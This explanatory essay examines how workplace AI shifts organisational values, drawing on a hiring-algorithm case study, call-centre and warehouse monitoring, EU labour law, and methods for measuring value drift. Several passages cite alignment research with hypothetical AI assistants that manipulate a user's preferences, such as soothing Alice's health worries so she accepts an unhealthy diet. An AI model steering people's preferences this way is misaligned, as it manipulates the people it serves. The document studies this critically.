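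Before the AI system arrived, the human resources (HR) team saw fairness mainly as keeping personal bias out of hiring. Recruiters removed CVs so that managers would judge candidates without them, and questioned managers who rejected someone for poor "cultural fit". Managers joked about the "bias-police" but generally agreed with the aim. One manager told his colleagues that he had ruled out a candidate as soon as the man walked in, because of the man's appearance, walk and speech, and invited them to challenge him.

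HR hoped that AI would reduce bias further, and ran a pilot in autumn 2017. More than 350 current candidates and 40 top-performing employees played computer games meant to measure traits such as assertiveness, and recorded answers to interview questions. The results suggested that assessors preferred extroverted candidates, although the top performers were less extroverted than the average employee. HR took this as confirmation of bias. But the sample of 40 top performers was small, and MultiCo had chosen it by appraisal scores. If managers gave those scores, as they usually do, HR was relying on managers' judgement of employees to show that managers assessed candidates poorly.

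The company's data analysts, known as the AI team, then built an algorithm that scored, as a percentage, how closely each candidate's traits matched those of the top performers. While they were building it, fairness took on three more meanings. The first was accuracy, because the score was supposed to predict job performance. The second was consistency, because every candidate would face the same comparison, and HR decided to reject those who fell below a fixed threshold. The third was correctability, meaning that people could fix mistakes, so HR kept a person involved at every step. Recruiters made the rejections themselves and scored the video interviews without the algorithm, which they did not yet trust for that purpose, and senior managers made the final choice.

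These meanings conflict more than they seem to. A fixed threshold is consistent because nobody makes exceptions to it, but people can correct its mistakes only by making exceptions. Nobody at MultiCo seems to have worried about this until real candidates arrived.

### Four groups with four complaints

Recruiters soon found that one threshold did not suit every programme. MultiCo's reputation in Germany was so strong that recruiters could demand a match of at least 85% for the management programme. They could not be so selective for a supply programme in the UK, where hiring managers still had places to fill. Recruiters also made exceptions for individuals, asking "Can we give him a chance?" about someone just below the threshold. As at the complaints desk, a practical problem with numbers changed the threshold, and therefore how much the score counted against other aims.

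The HR manager feared that these exceptions were making the process inconsistent. She asked the AI team to work out separate thresholds that reflected local conditions, and wanted them fixed for a whole recruitment cycle so that the process would be "super fair".

Managers objected that the scores were inaccurate. A sales manager wanted to hire his intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30%. The manager was furious and argued that human assessment should come first, while HR defended consistency. The intern took the result calmly. He said the score meant he could not concentrate, "which is kind of true", and that luckily his internship had not required the test.

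Other managers criticised the idea behind the algorithm. One feared that MultiCo would be "cloning people" if it selected everyone for the same traits. Some responded by looking for qualities the games did not measure, such as whether candidates who took the lead also let others speak.

Some candidates complained that they did not recognise themselves in their results, or that they had only been playing a game and had no chance to show what they could do. One demanded that MultiCo delete his data, and it did. Others went well beyond the small adjustments people make when they expect AI to assess them. One man with a very low score opened a second account with another email address, retook the test and scored highly. HR, which had been telling candidates that the games were impossible to fake, rejected him for gaining an unfair advantage. This was a reasonable response to cheating, but such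 a large rise on a second attempt may mean that the games partly measure practice or luck.

The AI team complained about the recruiters. Some had started using the algorithm later than others, and one had used the wrong version for an extra week, so a group of candidates had moved on without passing through it. The manager in charge of the analysis called this unfair, meaning that it was inconsistent and had spoiled her data.

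Yet the mistake gave HR some of its best evidence about the tool. One of the candidates who got past the algorithm received an offer from the sales programme in Spain, although his scores would normally have led to rejection. If everyone had followed the procedure, MultiCo would not have learned that its own assessors wanted him. In spring 2019, the AI team presented results showing that assessors had also turned down candidates with a 92% match. The HR manager questioned whether the AI assessment worked, while the analyst questioned the human assessment.

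The figures could not settle that argument, because a mismatch shows only that at least one of the two methods is wrong. MultiCo could have hired some people the algorithm rated poorly and some the assessors rated poorly, then compared their performance. It would first have had to agree on what good performance was, then find a way to measure it that did not depend on the same managers' opinions.

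### Neither frozen nor quiet

MultiCo's experience counts against the simplest version of the claim that AI freezes values. The fixed threshold did not last through its first recruitment season, and the person who most wanted to fix the priorities in place was an HR manager. But the fieldwork ended less than a year after the launch, before many other arrangements could have come to depend on the system, so it can't show whether the thresholds would have been as easy to change after ten years. The deeper priority, resemblance to existing top performers, also seems to have remained despite the managers' criticism.

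Value drift is also a poor description of most of what happened, because people noticed the conflicts and argued about them in meetings. But earlier, the vendor had promised "consistency and accuracy at every stage", and the HR team had started treating both as part of fairness, apparently without much debate about whether they belonged there. If the tool had worked smoothly, this might have become a case of drift.

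According to van den Broek and colleagues, AI shapes what people come to see as ethical. But the tool in their case could also have simply revealed disagreements that already existed. A sales manager has no reason to say that his judgement should outrank a formula until a formula rejects his intern. The researchers describe the additional meanings of fairness as previously latent. They also began observing after the launch, so their account that everyone had earlier agreed about fairness relies partly on people's memories. They call their findings preliminary, and without a similar company that had no AI, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

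The case gives some support to the claim that AI can keep values open to argument. People challenged the priorities themselves, and HR changed the thresholds in some cases and defended consistency in others. But nobody had planned for this, and it depended on conditions that many workplaces lack.

### Who was able to object

CEPS's *AI reveals what’s broken about organisations today* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels research institute, argues that AI makes old problems such as biased hiring visible and measurable, so that organisations can act on them. The MultiCo case partly supports this. The intern's manager could dispute a specific score of 30%, but a vague worry about whether the company appreciated the intern would have been hard to pursue.

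Visibility alone was not enough. The sales manager also had independent evidence because he had watched the intern work. The software did not reject anyone automatically, so recruiters could depart from its recommendation, and they met weekly to review the results. HR was recruiting for the managers who complained, so they were hard to ignore.

Candidates could see their results but had little other leverage. MultiCo had about a hundred applicants for each place, so losing any one of them mattered little. When one man asked the company to delete his data, it did, but it went on judging candidates the same way.

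For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call centre workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices recorded constantly, typically with software that analyses the sentiment of the call. The representatives said the scores could affect variable pay by up to 40%. Some workers' scores had fallen without explanation. Managers and vendors said the software scored only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also scored tone and might penalise certain accents.

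A worker who doesn't know the criteria can't easily argue that they are wrong. She can say that her score seems too low, and in some of the call centres she could ask a manager to review it. Workers felt less negative about the tools where it was easier to get a review. But many managers also seemed to have little understanding of the algorithms, and employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt the system. So even the better call centres mostly let workers dispute how the software had judged a call rather than what counted as a good one.

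### Tricks in the warehouse

Cheon and Erickson found still less open argument in Amazon's American warehouses, although workers there had plenty of complaints. The company tracks how many items each worker scans in an hour, which workers call their "rate". In online discussions, workers described a standard of just over 200 items an hour for new pickers, who collect goods from the shelves, and 420 in busy seasons. One worker said managers considered 99.6% of the required rate underperformance unless they thought there was a good excuse.

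The system also records gaps between scans as "time off task", and workers may have to explain them to a manager. The manager can correct the record, for instance if a conveyor belt has broken down. As at MultiCo, a human can overrule the software, but workers depend on that person's goodwill. One worker, who had an hour of work recorded as a break, said she was lucky to have a decent relationship with the management. Workers also believed that some managers hid hours in the system to make their departments look more productive.

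Workers have many tricks for satisfying the system. If it gives a picker a route with items too far apart, he can log out for five minutes, wait for it to give the route to somebody else, and log back in to get a better one. A worker shelving ten copies of a book can scan one copy ten times and then put all ten away together. One worker said he sometimes asked a friend at the next workstation to scan an item for him while he was away.

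Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks using the work of the sociologist Michael Burawoy. Burawoy worked in a machine factory and became absorbed in a game of beating its production quotas. He came to believe that the game made dull work bearable but also led workers to accept its rules. People trying to win at "rate" are not, at that moment, asking whether it makes sense to maximise rate. Many of the tricks therefore resist the software while helping to keep recorded productivity high, so Cheon and Erickson doubt that Amazon would hurry to stop them.

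Warehouse workers do have views about the system's priorities. One interviewee told a researcher that Amazon should reward people for handling large, awkward items, which would mean changing the system's weights. The study describes no forum at work where he could have argued for this. Amazon does survey its workers, and one question asks whether their manager treats them more like a number than a person, but that question is about the manager and doesn't cover the rate.

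Cheon and Erickson found little evidence of collective action. They suggest that scoring workers individually encourages them to respond individually, and that Amazon's monitoring and obstruction of union activity may also contribute. Workstations are isolated, so workers exchange most of their advice in online communities. The 16 interviewees came from those communities and none was a manager, so the study may miss arguments elsewhere in the company.

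People with low status can still challenge a system's aims. Cheon and Erickson cite research on YouTube creators who used social media to collectively pressure the company over the algorithms that determine which videos earn money. However, a warehouse picker whose picking rate is too low doesn't have an audience, as the creators did.

### Workarounds, complaints and changes of aim

People at MultiCo and in the warehouses did three different things that are easy to lump together as resistance.

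| Response | At MultiCo | In the warehouses | What happens to the priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working around the system | A candidate takes the test again under a new email address | A worker scans one book ten times | It stays, and the data may make it look achievable |
| Complaining about one decision | A sales manager disputes his intern's score | A worker explains a gap in her scans | It stays, even if the complaint succeeds |
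| Pressing for a change of aim | Recruiters and the HR manager seek different thresholds | An interviewee wants credit for awkward items, but has no forum | It may change |

Complaints about single decisions can lead to a change in the system's aim if somebody keeps track of them. At MultiCo, recruiters made so many exceptions to the threshold that the HR manager asked for new thresholds. In the warehouses, a manager who clears one worker's record solves that worker's problem but doesn't change the required rate. An employer could learn from appeals by recording how often managers overrule the system and why. If half of the successful appeals involved heavy items, the problem would probably be the target.

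### What workers can legally demand

Legal rights matter most to people who lack the sales manager's influence. A right to have a person review a decision helps when a score is wrong, but it does little for a worker who thinks the standard itself is wrong. The main European rules differ in how much they cover beyond individual decisions.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Individual decisions | The system's aims |
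|---|---|---|---|
| German co-determination | In force | Works councils must consent to hires and transfers in firms with more than 20 employees | Works councils must agree to monitoring systems, assessment criteria and selection guidelines |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December; four countries met it | Explanation and human review | Information and consultation |
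| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Human oversight | Employers must tell workers about the system |
| EU AI Act, ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since February 2025 | None | Rules out one use |
| EU Quality Jobs Act | In preparation | Undecided | Undecided |

German law gives staff the most say over workplace technology. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over some decisions, so the employer cannot go ahead without its agreement. These include decisions about technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and the courts apply the rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

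An employer also needs the works council's agreement to general criteria for assessing staff and to guidelines for selecting people for jobs, transfers or dismissal. Since 2021 the Act has stated that the rule on selection guidelines applies when AI helps to draw them up. When a works council has to assess AI, the law treats outside expertise as necessary, so the council does not have to prove the need for it. MultiCo's 85% threshold for its German programme looks very much like a selection guideline, so a works council there could probably have insisted on negotiating it.

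These rights have gaps. Many smaller German workplaces have no works council, and self-employed platform workers generally can't elect one. Works councils represent employees, not rejected applicants or frustrated callers. The right over monitoring may also not cover writing assistants. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see the data. Writing assistants could therefore change what counts as a good reason in employees' drafts without the works council having a right to object.

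The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million of them in the EU according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) summarises workers' rights under the directive as information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

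The right to information helps staff dispute a system's priorities because platforms must disclose the main parameters behind automated decisions and their relative importance. A courier could learn, for example, that accepting every order counts for more than delivering safely. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially, and must not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. But the representatives have no general veto, so a platform can hear their objections and still leave the priorities unchanged.

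For most of these workers, the rights do not yet exist in national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with those three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. A directive does not usually bind private companies until a country passes its own law, so a courier in France, where the government was still drafting one, cannot simply invoke the directive against a platform.

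The AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classes as high-risk many systems for recruiting, evaluating and managing workers, whose makers and users will have duties such as ensuring human oversight. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

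Even then, the duties will mainly make systems safer and easier to supervise. An employer could comply with all of them and still reward short calls over helpful ones. By contrast, the Act bans outright the practice of inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in the EU could not lawfully score its agents on how cheerful they sound, though software that analyses only a written transcript probably falls outside the ban. The UK has no equivalent law, so the agents in Pannini and Benassi's study can't rely on such a ban.

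Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can satisfy the EU's privacy rules and still set unreasonable targets. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to give all workers the same rights, including the right to know the criteria behind important decisions and the right to independent human review.

The European Commission is still preparing that Act. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, consultation with employers and unions ran until 28 September 2026, and the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several. The Commission is considering five areas, including algorithmic management, but Pape (2026) cautions in *Towards a quality jobs act* that it may not propose new measures in all of them. At the end of November, the responsible commissioner hoped to adopt a proposal in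 early December. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so workers will not be able to use it for some time.

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that the Act should support collective bargaining over the design of these systems, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence. Pannini and Benassi's interviews support this. Aloisi and De Stefano also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains, in response to employers who may fear that bargaining would make them lose the technology's benefits. The result is encouraging for consultation, but three firms are a small sample, and a union that could refuse a call centre's seven-minute target would have much more power than one that managers had only consulted.

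## Telling harmful value change from learning

If a union persuaded the call centre to drop its seven-minute target, the company's values would change. They may have changed once already, if years of weekly scores led managers to believe that a good call is a short one. Most people would welcome the union's change and worry about the earlier one. But in both cases the company ends up with a new standard, and the people who hold it think it is right.

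### Why keep a value fixed?

If a retailer refuses a late refund in March and pays an identical claim in June, the first customer has a fair complaint unless the retailer learned something in between. Fixed values also protect people with little influence, such as a pensioner making a complaint. The sales team has a say whenever the company reconsiders its priorities and the pensioner doesn't, so frequent changes will probably favour the sales team.

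People also fix a value because they expect to be tempted to drop it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore her earlier request and order fast food, and it is unclear which request the assistant should follow. Organisations often have a stronger reason than Alice to keep an earlier commitment, because breaking it can harm other people. If hospital managers relax a safety rule on a busy night, patients bear most of the risk.

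However, keeping a value fixed also preserves any flaws in it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns a man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If its designers train it to satisfy those initial preferences, it may keep encouraging the same patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

### Why let values move?

The philosophers van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, defend a more flexible view that draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey. They treat values as "evaluative devices", which people carry over from earlier experience, partly share, and use to judge situations. A value that worked well in old situations may work badly in new ones. On their account, a new technology can create a situation that makes people uneasy before they can say what is wrong. People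 try their existing values, find that these don't quite fit, and work out a better answer.

The new answer may apply only to the case at hand, which van de Poel and Kudina call value dynamism. If it carries over to other cases and changes the general value, they call it value adaptation. Occasionally people arrive at a new value, which is value emergence. The values may also stay the same while their relative importance changes.

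One example is Google Glass, the camera glasses that Google introduced in 2013. Google presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. That definition didn't protect people nearby, who couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming them. They began to discuss other aspects of privacy, such as the courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers. If everyone had kept to Google's definition, a diner who objected to the camera at the next table would have had no good way to explain her complaint.

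This defence works best for changes that people reach by thinking about a problem, as recruiters at MultiCo did when they found that one threshold did not suit every programme. It applies less well to managers who slip into treating short calls as good calls, because they may never have noticed a problem and so have no new answer to defend.

*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) covers more of these unplanned changes, listing six ways technology can change moral beliefs and practices. It can give people new options, make some options easier or harder to choose, enable new relationships, alter what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift the balance of power between them, and change how they perceive a situation.

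Effort and expectations seem especially relevant to AI at work. Danaher and Sætra suggest that when a value becomes harder to pursue, people may settle for an easier substitute. People who struggle to find the truth online, for example, may look for reassurance instead. Scoring software could have a similar effect by making one part of a value so easy to track that the other parts seem difficult by comparison.

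Expectations can rise to use up the time a technology saves. Some scholars argue that washing machines did not free women from housework, because families came to expect cleaner clothes. If AI lets staff answer an email in a minute, colleagues may start to think a reply after two hours is rude.

Knowing how a value changed doesn't settle whether the change was good. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) illustrates this with the contraceptive pill. Two people could agree about how the pill helped change sexual morality in the Netherlands and still disagree about whether this was progress. Van de Poel allows for four verdicts on any such change: progress, regress, morally neutral, or uncertain.

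He also suggests that if values are beliefs about what is good, new information or experience can justify changing them, just as it can justify changing other beliefs. An organisation whose values have changed through learning should therefore be able to say what it found out and why that supports the new priority.

### Four possible signs of harm

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Four criteria might help an organisation to tell them apart. A change looks harmful if:

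- the people it affects would reject it on reflection;
- it went unnoticed;
- the organisation cannot undo it;
- nobody with standing chose it, where standing means the authority to decide or a serious stake in the result.

Each criterion has some appeal. People who would reject a change have a reason to complain about it, and they can't complain about a change they haven't noticed. A mistake does more damage if nobody can correct it. Even a sensible priority seems to need someone entitled to set it. The three invented cases below show problems with these criteria.

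| Criterion | Hospital prizes measurable outcomes | Bank's model stops copying discrimination | Charity's staff endorse a narrower mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected on reflection | Patients would probably accept part of it | Not by the applicants it helps | Not by staff |
| Unnoticed | In part | Yes | Mostly |
| Cannot be undone | No | No | Harder each year |
| Not chosen by anyone with standing | The board chose the measures, not their side effects | Yes | The trustees chose the tool, not the mission |

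### The hospital

A hospital installs software that reports each ward's infections, readmissions and waiting times. Five years later, staff talk about good care mainly in terms of these measures. Staff on one ward have learned that their infection rate, which they had blamed on bad luck, was twice that of the ward next door, and they now take hand-washing much more seriously. But nurses also spend less time sitting with frightened patients, and doctors no longer mention comforting patients when they describe a good nurse.

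The two parts of this change should be judged separately. The ward learned something about infections that justifies giving them more weight, but nobody discovered that comforting patients matters less than they had thought. Comfort was given less weight because it competes for the same hours and the software doesn't record it, much as Danaher and Sætra's account of costs would predict.

The criteria work fairly well once the hospital judges the fall in infections separately from the loss of comfort. Patients would probably welcome the fall in infections and object to the loss of comfort, if they knew about it. The board chose to track infections and watched the rate fall, but it never decided that nurses should spend less time with frightened patients. It can still correct this by giving nurses time to comfort patients. A hospital that judged both changes together might abandon a life-saving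 measure or use the infection figures to defend the loss of comfort.

### The bank

In another example, a bank replaces a lending model trained on its own past decisions with one from a vendor. The old model copied the bank's habit of marking down women and foreign workers. The new model gives sex and foreign-worker status much less weight, because of something in its training that the bank did not ask for and has not noticed.

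Weller and Barkett's credit study suggests how large such a difference could be. The historical lender gave the feature combining sex and marital status a relative weight of 0.16, close to the 0.17 it gave length of employment. The language models gave the combined feature an average weight of 0.08. Those models were too inaccurate to use for lending, but a more accurate one might differ from past practice in the same direction.

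The bank's change was an improvement, but it meets two of the four criteria for harm because it went unnoticed and nobody with standing chose it. These two criteria detect a lack of control better than they detect a bad result. The bank became fairer by luck, and the next version of the model could undo the improvement without anyone noticing. The board should find out what happened and deliberately adopt the new policy rather than restore the old one.

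The outcome of reflection also depends on who is reflecting. Applicants who now get loans would endorse the change, but some long-serving loan officers might still prefer the old way after careful thought. Van de Poel points out that desires people endorse on reflection can still be unethical. He also cites the philosopher Graham Oddie, who showed that when members of a group adjust their desires to one another, a single egoist can end up with everyone wanting what he wants. A staff meeting about lending policy is therefore an unreliable test if the people the policy harmed are absent.

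The case also suggests that not every change should be easy to undo. Once the board has adopted the fairer policy, it should make that policy hard to reverse, as discrimination law does. Being able to undo a change matters most when people are unsure about it. Similarly, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that when an AI system influences what people want, the less certain its estimate of someone's preferences is, the more it should preserve that person's options.

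Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system can move people's preferences from the path those preferences would otherwise have taken. They acknowledge that this baseline is inadequate where existing preferences are discriminatory. At the bank, a strict limit on change would protect the prejudice.

### The charity

The last case is harder. A charity exists to help homeless people rebuild their lives. It adopts a tool that scores each applicant on their chance of keeping a tenancy for six months, and staff see those with the highest scores first. Six years later, staff think the charity exists to get people into tenancies. They describe people with serious addictions as "not tenancy-ready" and refer them elsewhere.

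The new phrase, "not tenancy-ready", probably contributes to the change because it makes a decision about whom to help sound like a fact about the applicant. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that a technology's moral effects depend partly on the concepts people use, such as "brain death" in medicine.

If a trustee asks staff to reflect on the change, staff say the charity used to attempt too much and now does one thing well. They are sincere, so the change seems to meet the first criterion, at least for staff. But their approval proves little, because they are judging the narrower mission by standards they developed while using the tool.

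Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a second version of Alice's story. Her assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied with her unhealthy diet, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified. Kanwal and Tran's formal test of reflective endorsement also has this weakness, because it uses a person's preferences at the end of the period. They therefore combine it with other constraints, including a limit on how much the system may influence people and a rule against making their factual beliefs less accurate.

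*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* argues that asking what people would want if they were fully informed does not address the deeper problem, because even informed people's preferences can change. The charity's staff may know every relevant fact about homelessness in their city and still care about different things from their predecessors.

We also can't dismiss a standard just because something influenced it. The charity's first employees got their idea of its mission from a founder, their training and their funders. If influence alone disqualified an endorsement, nobody's endorsement would count. The staff may also have been right to concentrate on tenancies. Perhaps most of the people they helped under the old approach were homeless again within a year.

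A formula seems unlikely to separate harmful value change from learning. Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal definitions of what it means for an AI system to serve someone whose preferences change. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing. They also found that changing the story around one of their examples, while keeping the mathematics the same, could make the same influence seem desirable. So a record of who approved of what, and when, omits something needed to judge whether a change was harmful.

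### Checking an endorsement

The trustees should first check that the endorsement is real. Van de Poel describes pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone follows a norm they privately reject because each person thinks the others believe in it. He cites surveys showing that female genital cutting is widespread in some countries where few people say they support it. The charity's staff might each miss the old mission and assume their colleagues don't. Anonymous questions about what they think, and what they believe their colleagues think, would reveal this.

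If the endorsement is sincere, the trustees can look for people whose standards developed without the tool, such as staff at a branch that never adopted it or experienced workers at another charity. The trustees could ask them to read 50 old applications and say whom they would help first. If they choose the same people as the charity's own staff, the tool probably isn't the reason for the narrower mission. If they choose differently, they may lack evidence that the tool provided, such as how often tenancies fail. The trustees could give them that evidence and ask again. If they still disagree with the staff, that is more worrying, though their own employers will have influenced them.

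Trustees can also check the recorded reasons for earlier decisions. Suppose the minutes from before the tool arrived show that staff gave priority to people with addictions because no other charity in the city would take them. The trustees can ask whether anyone has since addressed that reason. If another charity has opened a specialist service, the old reason no longer applies and the change looks like learning. If the reason is still true but people stopped mentioning it, the change looks more like drift.

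This check is probably the most useful, because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which mission is right. However, minutes contain the reasons people were willing to write down, which may not be the reasons they acted on. The earlier staff also shouldn't have a veto, because that would repeat the mistake of the chatbot that keeps serving Charlie's original preferences.

Finally, the trustees can ask people who have something at stake but did not work with the tool, especially the applicants the charity turned away. These applicants know what happened to them afterwards, which staff may not. But they also have an interest in the answer, as do funders, who may like tenancies because they are easy to count. Van de Poel asks whether moral experts or a democratic process should judge such changes, and leaves the question open. For a charity, it seems reasonable for outsiders to give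 evidence and the trustees to decide, as long as the trustees have to answer objections in writing.

None of these checks is neutral, but they tend to fail for different reasons. So if workers elsewhere, the old minutes and the rejected applicants all provide evidence of the same loss, the trustees should take it seriously even if their staff are content.

### Measuring the change

The trustees would find all this easier if someone had recorded how staff weighed cases before the tool arrived. Policy capturing, the method that Weller and Barkett used on language models, could provide such a record if a researcher applied it to an organisation's staff:

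1. Before the organisation adopts the tool, staff decide a few hundred realistic cases, and the researcher estimates their weights.
2. Each year afterwards, staff decide a closely matched set of cases with the tool switched off.
3. A similar branch without the tool does the same, since values may change for other reasons.
4. The researcher compares the weights across years and between branches.

The cases need to be matched because the tool may change which ones reach staff. The researcher should also split the first year's decisions into two random halves and estimate the weights separately for each. Any difference between the halves is noise, so a later change in the weights has to be clearly larger than that difference to be evidence of a real shift.

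It is tempting to reduce the comparison to a single cosine similarity, but the complaints desk's two sets of weights score about 0.89 out of 1 and still put different customers first. The problem gets worse if the weights move gradually. Here the desk shifts 0.05 from revenue to vulnerability each year:

| Year | Weights (revenue, urgency, vulnerability) | Similarity to previous year | Similarity to year 0 | Who comes first |
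|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | – | – | Corporate customer |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Corporate customer |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Pensioner |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 | Pensioner |
| 4 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.89 | Pensioner |

A manager who compares each year with the year before will see 0.99 every time and conclude that nothing is changing. Comparing with year 0 is better, but the similarity is still 0.97 in year 2, when the order reverses. The score is also the same whichever direction the weights move. If the desk had started with the weights in the bottom row and moved up the table, the similarity between the first and last years would still be 0.89, but the pensioner would have lost her place instead of gaining it.

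It therefore helps to count how many pairs of cases change order. Kanwal and Tran mention measures of this kind as one way to compare a person's short-term wants with their deeper values. A hundred complaints make 4,950 pairs, and the researcher can list the swapped pairs and see what sort of customer has moved down. A manager would learn far more from a list of 300 swaps in which vulnerable people nearly always move down than from a similarity of 0.97.

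Weights show how much a value counts, but not what people mean by it. The desk could keep the weight on vulnerability at 0.4 while staff gradually come to describe only people with a medical diagnosis as vulnerable. To detect this, the researcher can ask staff each year to rate how vulnerable similar customers are, as well as to decide whom to help.

She also has to choose which features to include, and records that predate the software are the safest source. If the hospital's researcher takes her list from the current dashboard, it won't include patients' fear, and she may conclude that the nurses' priorities have hardly changed.

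## Designing AI so that its priorities stay open to challenge

If the researcher found that nurses now give less weight to patients' fear, somebody would need to be able to act on that finding. A nurse who spots a wrong figure on the dashboard can ask for a correction, but it is much less clear whom she should ask to add something the dashboard leaves out, or to reconsider whether a dashboard should define good care at all.

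### Decisions, rules and aims

People can contest an AI system's actions at three levels, each requiring different evidence and a response from different people. The woman who returned her broken kettle on day 34, after a stay in hospital, could object at any of them.

| Level | Her objection | Who could accept it | What would help her case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | My hospital stay was an exceptional circumstance | A clerk or supervisor | A letter from the hospital |
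| Rule | Thirty days is too short for people who are ill | Whoever owns the refund policy | Figures on how many late claims follow an illness |
| Aim | Treating honest customers well matters more than catching dishonest ones | The board | Reasons, since no figure would settle it |

Most appeal procedures can change only the individual decision. A patient who wins her appeal gets her refund, but the policy stays the same and the next patient has to appeal too. Many of the European rights to human review have the same limit.

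What she can contest also depends on what the retailer tells her. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of AI in public services, reports a distinction between explanations and justifications. An explanation might be that the model estimated a 23% chance that she was lying, and that the retailer refuses claims above 20%. That helps her dispute the estimate. To dispute the 20% threshold, she needs a justification for what it implies, which is that the retailer treats refusing an honest customer as only a quarter as bad as paying a dishonest one.

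### Questions that more data cannot settle

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that better data or a better model cannot always settle a dispute about aims. They distinguish normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it, as when a new assistant doesn't know that the firm answers every complaint within a day. Under normative indeterminacy, the people concerned have no shared standard for the system to learn.

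In a 2020 version of the paper, Dobbe and colleagues give the example of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. Rekognition wrongly matched some members, and a disproportionate share of them, 40%, were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a risky task. Even if the two sides accepted every test result, they could still disagree about whether a product is safe when its customers can choose a dangerous setting, and more tests would not settle who should bear that risk.

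Dobbe and colleagues explain such cases with an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when they are comparable in importance but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Chang calls a choice between them a hard choice. Philosophers often test for parity by imagining a small improvement to one option. Suppose a manager at the complaints desk can't say whether the corporate customer or the pensioner should come first. If the two cases were exactly equal, an extra £10 of revenue at risk in one of them should settle the matter. It doesn't, so the cases are not equal, even though she may have all the facts about both customers. On Chang's view, she can still choose rationally by committing herself to one of the considerations. The desk would then put vulnerable customers first because the company has decided to stand for that, not because anyone has measured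 which case matters more.

An organisation's sales and customer care teams may commit to different priorities, so Dobbe and colleagues treat hard choices as political. Whoever sets the weights used to score the options chooses for everyone, and the resulting score makes that choice hard to see because 0.56 looks plainly greater than 0.46.

Not everyone accepts that values can be on a par, but the practical advice holds even if they can't. Some philosophers think that vague questions, such as how many grains of sand make a heap, have exact answers that we don't know. Developers with a similar view of values try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Even if they are right, there is no agreed method for finding the exact worth of a customer's vulnerability, so the company still needs a fair way to decide and a way to change its mind.

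Dobbe and colleagues advise developers to give people a way to dissent throughout development. When developers define the problem, they have to include enough people to make the result legitimate, but not so many that they can't reach a decision. When they choose features, they may leave out something important or distort it, for instance by counting only customers with a medical diagnosis as vulnerable. When they optimise the system, it may meet its specification but work badly in practice. Once it is running, people need to be able to leave ("exit") or press for changes ("voice"). Voice matters more to most employees, because leaving means finding another job. If people still can't agree on what the system should represent, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep open the option of not building it.

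The framework is better at telling developers when to listen than at telling them whose objection should win.

### Disagreement as a normal state

Agonism, the view that lasting disagreement is healthy, is one reason not to look for a final winner among competing values. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued in 1999 for an "agonistic pluralism", in which people with opposed values treat one another as legitimate adversaries rather than enemies. She distrusts consensus because it tends to hide the people who lost the argument. On this view, the order of priorities at the complaints desk is a temporary settlement between sales and customer care, and it would be a bad sign if nobody objected to it.

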